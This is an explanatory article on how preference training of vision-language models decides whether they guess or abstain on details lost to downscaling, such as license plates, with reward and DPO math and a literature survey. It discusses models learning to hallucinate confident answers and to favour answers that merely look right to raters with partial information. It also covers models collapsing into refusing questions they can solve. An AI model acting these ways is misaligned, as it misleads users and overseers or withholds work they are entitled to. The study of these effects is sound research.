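# Preference optimization on image details a model cannot perceive

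## How image details get lost, and how preference training works

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers often finish its training with preference data. People or other AI models compare two answers about the same image and mark the better one, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Some of these comparisons concern details the model cannot make out. For example, a user might ask for the plate number of a parked car far down the road in a street photograph 4000 pixels wide. A person can read the plate by zooming in on the original. The model, which received a much smaller copy, can write seven plausible characters or reply that the plate is too small to read. Preference training can strengthen either habit, depending on what the raters reward. The result also depends on the stage at which the detail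 was lost, because a model can only learn to match its answers to evidence it receives.

Traffic cameras often capture number plates illegibly. In *LPLCv2*, Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,487 plates from traffic cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná and graded 5,362 of them, about one in eight, as illegible. A person can still identify every character on plates one grade up, labelled "poor", but the best plate-reading software in earlier tests got the whole plate right only 72% of the time. General-purpose vision-language models don't avoid this problem, since they often give unstable results when fed blurred plates directly, according to *LP-LLM* (2026).

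### From pixels to features

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes in small images by today's standards. Its dimensions are fixed and public, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The model has three parts: a vision encoder, which turns pixels into numerical features; a connector, which translates those features into the format the language model uses for words; and the language model itself.

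As *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes, the software first pads the photograph to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides that square into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and produces one list of numbers per patch, 576 in all. The connector converts each list for the language model. The language model receives the converted lists and the user's question, but not the original photograph, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

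Shrinking 4000 pixels to 336 divides every length by 11.9. Suppose the plate measures 200 by 50 pixels in the original, which is large enough for a person to read easily. In the copy it measures about 17 by 4, so its area falls from 10,000 pixels to about 70, and each of its seven characters gets less than two and a half pixels of width. The plate is a little wider than one patch and less than a third of a patch tall. Depending on where the grid lines fall, it touches between two and six patches, all of which also contain parts of the bumper or road.

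LLaVA-1.5 almost certainly can't read the plate at that size. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven recent models on random five-character codes. On the smallest images, 1024 pixels wide, the models needed capital letters roughly 4 to 6 pixels tall to read half of the codes correctly. The whole plate in LLaVA-1.5's copy is about 4 pixels tall, and its letters are shorter than that. Current services keep much more of a photograph's resolution (recent Claude models would receive this one at a width of 2212 pixels), so the car would have to be further away for its plate to become unreadable, but the same division still determines which details survive.

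### Four places where the detail can go missing

The simplest case is a detail that was never in the file, such as the text on a license plate when the car was moving, it was raining, or somebody stood in front of the plate. Software that tries to restore lost sharpness is a poor solution, since Wojcik and colleagues judge it not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use and note that it can even damage good images. The model should abstain, and preferably ask for a better picture. In Wojcik and colleagues' collection, some otherwise illegible plates became readable because the camera could zoom.

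In the street photograph, by contrast, the file is fine and downscaling removed the plate. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) lists this as one of three main ways models fail on large images. The lost detail cannot be recovered from the downscaled copy, but it can easily be recovered from the original. A 336-pixel square cropped around the plate would reach LLaVA-1.5 without shrinking, and the plate would be about 14 patches wide instead of one. So the model should crop the image if it has a tool for that. Otherwise, it should say that it cannot read the plate at this size and ask for a closer view.

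Downscaling also creates a problem for preference data when raters see the original image. A rater can read a license plate and reward the answer that gives the correct number, even though nothing in the model's downscaled input distinguishes that number from a wrong one.

A detail can also be present in the pixels but missing from the features. Patch boundaries can split a small object into pieces (*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2024). The connector loses information too. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector and found that 40 to 60% changed. Patches that lost a lot of information also predicted where models struggled with questions.

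Schild and de Melo provide perhaps the clearest evidence that models can miss information present in an image. They enlarged test images by interpolation, which adds pixels but no information, and several models became more accurate at 1.5 times the original size. Those models had therefore been failing to extract something that was already there. Other models got worse as soon as the images were enlarged, and the questions were general ones about charts, mathematics and everyday scenes, so the result doesn't establish that enlargement helps with reading license plates. The practical response is to crop and enlarge first, and to abstain if that does not help.

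In all of these cases the plate is below perceptual resolution, meaning its value cannot be recovered from the features the model receives, even if a person can see it in the original image.

In the remaining case, the features contain the answer but the language model does not use it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the answer from the model's internal state at each layer. They tested two versions of the model Qwen2.5-VL. Among the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a probe at some intermediate layer put more than half of its probability on the true count in 49.8% of cases for the smaller version and 62.5% for the larger. Later layers then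 favoured the language prior, which is what the model expects from text and past data alone. Training such a model to abstain would be a mistake, and a sharper image would not obviously help, because the model needs to make better use of the evidence it already has.

When a model answers an ordinary question about an image wrongly, its image features often still support the right answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the colour, material and shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs and used a probe to test whether the features supported the right answer. They estimate that unused evidence explains 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probe. Directing more attention to the right object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had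 found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors.

Those percentages can't be applied to number plates. A colour is still recognisable when seventy pixels blur together, and it has perhaps a dozen possible values. A plate number has many millions, and it is useless unless every character is preserved. A noise test by Veikherman and colleagues also suggests that a sufficiently degraded object leaves the model no evidence to ignore. As they raised the noise on the target object from 0 to 90%, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which the probe could find the evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%.

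A wrong plate number looks the same in all four cases. Raters compare finished answers, so their label doesn't record which case they were looking at, and the rest of training is based on that label.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Before training on comparisons, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. It minimizes the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples, where $x$ is the input (the image and the question), $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives that answer. If an example answer contains a plate number, training raises the probability of that number whether or not the image features encode it. From their work on LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues suspected that enough such examples teach a model to hallucinate.

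Preference optimization instead trains on pairs of answers to the same input, a preferred answer $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loser"). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that, unlike supervised fine-tuning, this training works on whole responses and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

To turn pairs into something a computer can optimize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

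$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers' scores are equal, each wins half the time. The higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time if the gap is one, and 88% if it is two. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to economists' models of choice, in which people act on a true utility plus random noise. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for one image doesn't change these odds, so no particular score marks an answer as acceptable. The scores only rank answers against each other, so one answer to the plate question will still win even if both are guesses.

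A reward model is a second network, trained on the comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. In its usual form it is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its own parameters. Its training loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, which falls as the model scores winners further above losers. Reinforcement learning then has the vision-language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts $\theta$ to maximize

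$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly because its training data contained nothing like them.

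The exact solution to this problem gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it reweights what the reference model already does. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference model guesses a plate number 90% of the time and declines 10% of the time. If declining has a reward one point higher than any guess, its odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the trained model declines 45% of the time. If the reward for declining is instead one point lower, the trained model declines 1.5% of the time.

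Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets there without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around: if the best model follows from the reward, then the reward can be written in terms of the best model, as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the same input. That extra term cancels when one subtracts two rewards. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the model and its reference:

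$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $x$ is the image with its question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function defined above, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ again controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. The fraction in $g_\theta$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start the two models are identical, so $g_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, or about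 0.69. The loss falls as $g_\theta$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $g_\theta$ for the rejected one. The largest updates come from pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Lambert reports that this happens in practice, and that some researchers think the freed probability goes to answers outside the training data. In the number plate example, a model trained to prefer one number over another might therefore end up writing a third number or declining to answer, and the training pair doesn't determine which.

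DPO is still widely used because it is simple, although Lambert notes that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in several comparisons. He also notes that a strong AI model now does the rating in most popular DPO datasets. Neither the DPO loss nor the reward model's loss contains a term for whether the detail was visible, so visibility can affect training only through the preference comparisons.

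### Measuring abstention

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) count wrong attributes and relations as hallucinations, as well as invented objects, so a made-up license plate on a real car qualifies.

Abstention means declining to give the requested detail because the image, as the model receives it, does not contain enough information to determine that detail. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a set of physics questions about videos, has a workable rule for separating abstention from hedging: a reply that sounds unsure but still commits to an answer counts as an answer. "Possibly ABC 1234, though it is blurry" is therefore a hedge. Whether a model abstains can depend on its instructions. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on unanswerable questions from VizWiz, a collection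 of visual questions from people with impaired sight. When they told the model to reply "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient, the share of these questions on which it did so rose from 11.1% to 67.8%.

That figure covers only unanswerable questions, so it leaves out the opposite error, false abstention, in which the model declines a question it could have answered from the image. A hypothetical set of 100 questions shows why false abstention must also be counted. The detail reaches the model's features in 60 of them but not in the other 40.

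| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Justified abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Declines selectively | 54 | 4 | 36 | 6 |

The model that always declines never hallucinates, but nobody would use it. Two of the 62 right answers from the model that always answers are lucky guesses, which most scoring would credit in full. Abstention recall and abstention precision separate the models more sharply. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were justified. The model that always declines has 100% recall and 40% precision, while the selective model has 90% recall and 86% precision. Real models do much worse than the selective model. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that no model scored above 55% on both measures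 for spatial questions with occluded objects.

A model is well calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred plate readings it gives with 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. A calibrated model can abstain by declining to answer whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, but how many questions it must decline depends on how well its confidence separates those it can answer from those it cannot. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) measured this on 1,440 claims about whether an object was in a picture, using a score for how much each claim depended on the image. To keep the hallucination rate at or below 5%, the model could assert only 18% of the claims, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. With a 20% limit, it could still assert only 40%.

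## Theory: what the training signal rewards when the detail is invisible

A calibrated model could decline to answer whenever its confidence is low, but it will learn to do so only if declining earns more reward than guessing. That depends on how often raters catch a wrong answer and how heavily they penalise it. Simple algebra gives the point at which declining and guessing earn the same reward. The probabilities, penalties and win rates in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

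### The best policy for a model that cannot see the detail

Let $v$ be the original image and $z$ the model's input, which consists of the image features and the question. Suppose two street photographs differ only in the number on a distant car's plate. If downscaling erases the number, both photographs give the same $z$ for the same question, so the model must assign the same probabilities to its answers. The reward $r(v,y)$ for an answer $y$ can still differ between the photographs, because a rater who sees the original can read the number.

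For the model, then, the reward that counts is an average over all the images that share $z$, weighted by how common they are: $\bar r(z,y) = \mathbb{E}[r(v,y) \mid z]$. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is unaffected, since the reference model also receives only $z$. The training objective splits into a separate problem for each $z$. Each has the standard form, whose exact solution Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, apply to vision-language models. With the average reward put in, the best policy is

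$$\pi^*(y \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid z)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(v,y) \mid z]}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula takes the reference model's probability for an answer, scales it up or down according to how well that answer would do on average across all the images the model cannot tell apart, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the model's features show that the last digit of a license plate is either a 3 or an 8, and it is a 3 in 70% of images with those features. A right digit earns 1, a wrong digit earns −1 and abstaining earns 0, so the average rewards are 0.4 for "3", −0.4 for "8" and 0 for abstaining. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy says "3" on 61% of these images, says "8" on 12% and abstains on 27%. A rater with the original image can tell which digit is right, but the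 policy responds with the same probabilities in both cases because the features are the same.

In practice, two photographs rarely produce identical features, so a model trained repeatedly on a small set can memorise that the street with the red awning goes with a certain number. This raises its reward on the training photograph but does not help it on any other.

### When guessing pays

Suppose the model's best guess is right with probability $p$. When it is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability $d$. A right answer earns 1, and so does a wrong one that the rater misses. A caught error costs $c$, and abstention earns $b$. The expected reward of guessing is

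$$p + (1-p)(1-d) - (1-p)\,d\,c \;=\; 1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+c),$$

and guessing wins when this exceeds $b$.

Suppose a guess is correct with probability $p = 0.2$, correct answers and uncaught errors earn a reward of 1, caught errors earn −1, and abstention earns 0. If the rater catches every error, a guess has an expected reward of −0.6, so the model should abstain. If the rater catches half of them, the expected reward rises to +0.2, and training favours guessing even though four in five guesses are wrong. Training favours guessing whenever the rater catches fewer than 62.5% of errors.

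Solving for $p$ instead gives the confidence above which a model should answer, $1 - \frac{1-b}{d(1+c)}$. With $b$ at zero, it comes out as follows:

| Cost of a caught error | Raters catch all errors | Three in four | Half | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always guess | always guess | always guess | always guess |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | always guess | always guess |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 50% | always guess |
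| 9 | 90% | 87% | 80% | always guess |

The column for perfect raters is a classical result, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits to Chow (1970). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start from the desired threshold and work out the penalty. If a model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, an error should lose it $t/(1-t)$ points. The common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error therefore fixes the threshold at 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. The row with no penalty for errors is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

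A penalty for wrong answers quickly loses its effect when raters miss errors. If they catch only one error in ten, even a 9-point penalty leaves the model better off guessing. Rewarding abstention helps. With a 1-point penalty and raters who miss half the errors, half a point for abstaining brings the confidence above which guessing beats abstaining back to 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found in training experiments that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the same comparison between answering and abstaining partway through a response, so a model could describe the car and stop before giving the plate number.

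In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether training finds the threshold. They gave a reward of $b$ for one kind of response without checking it, and a reward of $r$ for another kind only if a checker accepted it. In their grade-school maths experiment, the unchecked response was "I don't know" and the checked one was an answer, so the rule predicts that a model keeps answering as long as $pr > b$. Across seven set-ups, most of them logic puzzles or code, no run above this threshold ended with the model abandoning the checked response.

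Some runs slightly below the threshold did not collapse, because practice raised the model's success rate before it stopped trying. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker on the logic puzzles with a lottery that rewarded attempts at the model's starting success rate, so that improvement did not increase the reward. Every lottery run below the threshold collapsed. Training on a detail missing from the features should have the same result, since practice cannot teach a model to read a plate it never receives. For such details, a collapse into "I don't know" would be the right outcome.

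The collapse can spread to plates the model can read. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each question had its own parameter, training would settle near the right threshold, with the log-odds of answering shifted by the expected score divided by $\beta$. A real model shares its parameters across questions. When guessing on everything loses points on average, updates to these shared parameters can push the model towards refusing everything, and the penalty for leaving the reference model fades along with the reward signal that should correct the drift. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one experiment stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve.

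Rewards are commonly scaled by dividing each one by the spread within its group of sampled responses, which adds another distortion. Che and colleagues show that once answers become rare, this scaling makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who sets the penalty to 4.5, intending a threshold of 82%, then gets a threshold of 50%.

Rewarding the cautious response too much causes a similar problem. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded two code models for finding bugs at three times the break-even rate, the models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy. A large reward for abstaining on unreadable plates could likewise make a model abstain on readable ones.

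None of these rewards teaches a model to report its confidence. With a threshold of 50%, a model that is 51% sure of a plate and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and neither gets any reward for telling the user how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt and checking that the model answers or abstains correctly as the threshold changes. So far, models follow such instructions poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a test in which GPT-4o, told to answer when at least 10% sure, still abstained on 47% of items. A separate approach is to use rewards that score the model's stated confidence directly.

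### One guess against one abstention in DPO

DPO never receives these rewards as numbers, only the winner of each comparison. Take one guess and one abstention for the same image and question, and let $w$ be the share of raters who prefer the guess. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference matches the raters' log-odds, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. Substituting this into the DPO formula gives

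$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{guess})}{\pi_\theta(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{guess})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the last term is a tenth power. If a guess wins 55% of comparisons, its odds against abstention are multiplied by about 7.4, so a model that guessed 90% of the time before training guesses 98.5% of the time afterward. If the guess wins 27%, the odds fall to about 0.00005 of their starting value, and the same model ends up guessing about once in 2,300 attempts.

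Both win rates can arise from the rewards above if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The guess with a 20% chance of being right looks right to the rater 60% of the time, because raters miss half of its errors. It wins 73% of those comparisons and 27% of the others, or about 55% overall. A guess at all seven characters is almost always wrong, and if the rater always notices, it wins 27% of the time. So a modest difference in how carefully raters check leads to a much larger difference in behaviour. A larger $\beta$ reduces this effect; at 0.5, the 55% guess gains only a factor of 1.5. A real training run may also stop well short of the exact solution.

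Training on comparisons also underweights severe errors. For example, a model might guess a blurred dosage on a medicine bottle correctly three times in four. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, abstaining has a reward of 0, and an error has a reward of −10 because somebody could take the wrong dose. The average reward of guessing is −1.75, so the model should abstain. But a correct guess beats abstention 73% of the time, so even if wrong guesses always lose, guessing wins about 55% of comparisons, and DPO would favour it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when a preference depends on something the learner does not receive, training on comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate, not their average reward. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons has the same problem.

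The calculation is exact for two answers, but it may not be for three or more. Raters might prefer a confident guess to a hedge, a hedge to an abstention, and an abstention to a confident guess. No set of scores can represent that cycle, and Wills and colleagues show that a bigger model doesn't help. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds that when a model is too limited to fit all the comparisons, the outcome can depend on how often each pair appears in the data, and can even be the reverse of what was intended. A model trained on thousands of readable plates and a few dozen unreadable ones could therefore learn the wrong habit on the unreadable ones, even if the raters judged every one of those well.

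### Who can see the detail

The chance of catching an error depends on whether the rater can see the detail, and the chance of guessing right depends on whether the model can see it, which gives four cases.

If both the rater and the model can see the detail, preference training works as intended. The rater can check the plate number, the model has the evidence to get it right, and the rater prefers a correct answer to an abstention. Training should teach the model to read plates and to answer.

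When only the rater can see the detail, as with a photograph that is downscaled for the model but not for the rater, the outcome depends on who wrote the answers. If the model wrote them, the rater will catch its wrong guesses and prefer abstention. But many datasets take the preferred answer from a person or a stronger model that could read the plate, so that answer is always a correct number. The model cannot learn which number is correct, since its features don't contain it, but it can learn that giving a specific number scores higher than admitting the plate is too small. In terms of the formula, the guesses in the data are nearly always right, but the model's later guesses will almost never be. This is probably the most treacherous of the four cases, because every label in the dataset is accurate.

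The model can also see more than the rater, for instance when it receives an enlarged crop and the rater only glances at a thumbnail. The rater then can't tell a correct reading from a plausible wrong one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that reinforcement learning from raters with partial information favours whatever looks best to them. A model could learn to replace an odd but correct licence plate number with a more ordinary one. If raters instead mark down every claim they can't verify, the model could learn to withhold numbers it reads correctly.

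If neither the model nor the rater can see the detail, as with a plate blurred by motion in the original file, what training rewards depends a lot on what raters think their job is. Raters who check only whether a number looks plausible will catch few errors, so training will reward guessing. Raters who check whether the image supports the number can reject every guess without knowing the right answer, because they can see the blur. Good instructions to raters can therefore help more here than when only the rater can see the plate, since in that case nothing shows the rater that the model can't see it.

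A training set usually mixes these cases, and the model's features don't show which version of the image the rater saw. Training therefore depends on the average chance of catching an error. Suppose half of the comparisons come from raters who see the original and catch every error, and half from raters who see a thumbnail and catch one in five. On average they catch 60%, just below the 62.5% needed to make abstention worthwhile for the earlier guess with a 20% chance of being right. The raters who see thumbnails therefore tip the reward toward guessing.

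### What the loss never asks of the model

Apart from problems with raters, a model can also learn to answer from the language prior because the loss does little to reward using the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves two propositions about this for supervised fine-tuning. In both, $Q$ is the question, $V$ is the image and $A$ is the example answer.

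Proposition 1 compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image entirely. The difference between their losses is exactly

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. This is the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer, once the question is known. If nearly every banana in the training photographs is yellow, a model can ignore the picture when asked about a banana's colour at almost no cost. In the ten collections of questions that Ahmed and colleagues used, ranging from chest X-rays to text in street scenes, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. They are careful to note that the proposition shows only that the loss permits a model that ignores images, not that training will produce one.

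The proposition assumes that the model can use everything in the image. A model that receives only $z$ can gain at most the information that $z$ carries about the answer. If downscaling has removed a plate number, $z$ carries almost no information about it, so a model that inspects the features carefully gets no lower loss than one that answers from the question alone. Ahmed and colleagues also propose an extra loss that rewards tying the answer to the correct image, but they note that it has no effect when the image carries no information about the answer.

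Proposition 2 concerns images that are missing or that belong to another question. Ordinary training examples always pair a question with its own image, so the loss has no term for the model's answer when the image is blank. Two models with identical losses could therefore behave differently, with one declining to answer and the other making something up. Ahmed and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that a model answers as if it had seen the most likely image for the question, which is a reasonable guess about real models.

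Training data contain ordinary street photographs with tiny licence plates, so Proposition 2 does not quite describe this case. The loss is computed on the model's answers about these photographs, and it favours giving a plate number whenever the example answers give one.

Proposition 2 applies directly to preference training. DPO averages over the comparisons in its dataset, and reinforcement learning over the images and questions developers supply, so neither has a term for blank images unless somebody includes some. The exact formula in Proposition 1 does not carry over, because the loss is different, but the same reasoning applies. Wills and colleagues describe DPO as ordinary label prediction, where the label records which answer won. Ignoring the image then raises the loss only by as much as the image reveals about the winner once the question and both answers are known. If raters favour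 the more specific answer whatever the image shows, ignoring the image does not raise the loss at all. Xu (2026) draws the same broad conclusion in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, that neither kind of training explicitly forces answers to rest on the image.

Preference data can, however, make the preferred answer depend on the image. Suppose raters compare the same two answers to the same question, a plate number and "I can't read it", once with a sharp photograph and once with a blurred one. If they prefer the number for the sharp photograph and the abstention for the blurred one, a model can predict their preference only by using the image. The labels then provide information about visibility that the loss itself lacks.

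### The limit set by the reference model

Even raters who always reward abstention may have little effect if the reference model almost never abstains, because the optimal policy only rescales that model's probabilities. Yu and colleagues conclude that, under DPO, an answer with almost no probability under the reference model keeps almost none as long as the scaling factor is bounded, even if the training data marks that answer as preferred.

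How often the trained model abstains depends heavily on $\beta$ and on how often it abstained before training. Suppose abstention wins 73% of comparisons against a guess. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of abstention by about 21,000. A model that started by abstaining once in a million attempts ends up abstaining about 2% of the time, and one that started at once in 10,000 ends up at about 68%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only 7.3, and the second model still abstains less than 0.1% of the time.

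This limit is absolute only when the reference model gives a response zero probability, which language models practically never do for a possible sequence of words. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it mathematically impossible for DPO to teach a response that the reference model would never give. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a precise version for responses in the training data: the best policy gives a response zero probability exactly where the reference model does. If raters prefer abstention unanimously, the result of Wills and colleagues implies an unbounded factor, so training could in principle make even a very rare response arbitrarily likely.

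The new model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio between their probabilities is initially 1 for every answer, however rare, and the pair gets the same weight as any other. Zhang and colleagues overlook this when they also argue that the training signal vanishes for such rare answers because the ratio goes to infinity. The limit is therefore practical. Abstention starts out so unlikely that it will remain unlikely if the preference is bounded, $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the reference, or the training run is short.

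The comparisons also have to include abstentions. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO has no direct signal to raise a good answer that the comparisons leave out. This is a risk when developers sample answers from the model itself, which is otherwise the better way to expose its recurring errors. If a model abstains once in 10,000 attempts and developers sample ten answers to each of a thousand questions, they will get about one abstention, and raters will mostly be choosing between wrong plate numbers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that the probability these answers lose can go to answers outside the comparisons. But if the model nearly always guesses, that probability is more likely to go to another invented number than to an abstention.

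The filter in Yu and colleagues' method can remove the questions on which the model most needs to learn to abstain. The method samples several answers to each question, labels each one as hallucinated or not, and discards the question if all the answers get the same label. This makes sense for most questions because it keeps hallucinations out of the preferred answers. But if a plate is invisible to the model and the model always guesses, every sampled answer is a hallucination, so the filter discards the question.

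Some models abstain more often before preference training. LLaVA-1.5 declined 11.1% of the unanswerable VizWiz questions even without being instructed to. From that starting rate, an abstention that wins 55% of comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$ would rise to about 48%. If a model hardly ever abstains, developers can use supervised fine-tuning on examples that decline to answer before starting preference training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that this preparation can improve abstention recall if developers apply it carefully.

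## Experiments with training captions that say more than the model can see

Supervised fine-tuning can prepare a model to abstain, but in practice it often makes the model less likely to do so. Developers like to train vision-language models on long, detailed captions, and the person or stronger AI model that writes a caption may see things that the model being trained cannot.

Several groups tested the effect of such captions, mostly in 2023 and 2024 on small open models such as LLaVA. Their experiments involve no raters, so they isolate one part of the theory, namely what a model learns from accurate answers about details it cannot see. Most use CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the picture. It gives the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented.

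### Sharper images, same captions

Liu and colleagues, who built LLaVA-1.5, found that the model hallucinated significantly less when they raised its input to 448 by 448 pixels without changing the training captions. Because the captions still contained the same mistakes, they came to doubt the usual explanation in 2023, which was that such mistakes cause hallucinations. They concluded that a model can tolerate a few mistakes in its data, and that it learns to hallucinate when too many of the training details are finer than its input can show.

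They gave no figures for this drop. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the sharper input raised their 13-billion-parameter model's scores by half a point at most. That isn't strong evidence against them, because POPE scores are a poor guide to how often a model invents objects in its captions. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the model Shikra beat three others on POPE's two harder sets of questions, yet put invented objects in 83% of its detailed captions, the highest share of the four.

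Zhai and colleagues also measured directly how resolution affects captions. They had a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA describe 100 photographs at three resolutions, then used GPT-4 to check the objects mentioned in the captions.

| Input width (pixels) | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | Share of real objects mentioned | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
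| 112 | 79% | 21.7% | 32.0% | 110 |
| 224 | 74% | 19.3% | 32.8% | 113 |
| 336 | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% | 109 |

The captions stayed about equally long, so the model did not avoid errors by writing less. The 112-pixel row looks unreliable because all its figures match those Zhai and colleagues give for a smaller model at 224 pixels, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. Without that row, only the fall from 74% to 64% remains, which is ten captions out of 100 and could partly be luck. When the smaller model went from 224 to 336 pixels, the share of captions with an invented object stayed at 79%, although the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 21.7% to 18.9%.

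A more basic problem is that raising the resolution changes two things at once. The model can see more of the details that the training captions describe, which should teach it to guess less. But it also sees the test photographs better, so it would make fewer mistakes even if training had taught it nothing about guessing. Separating these effects requires changing the captions while keeping the resolution fixed.

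### More detail at the same resolution

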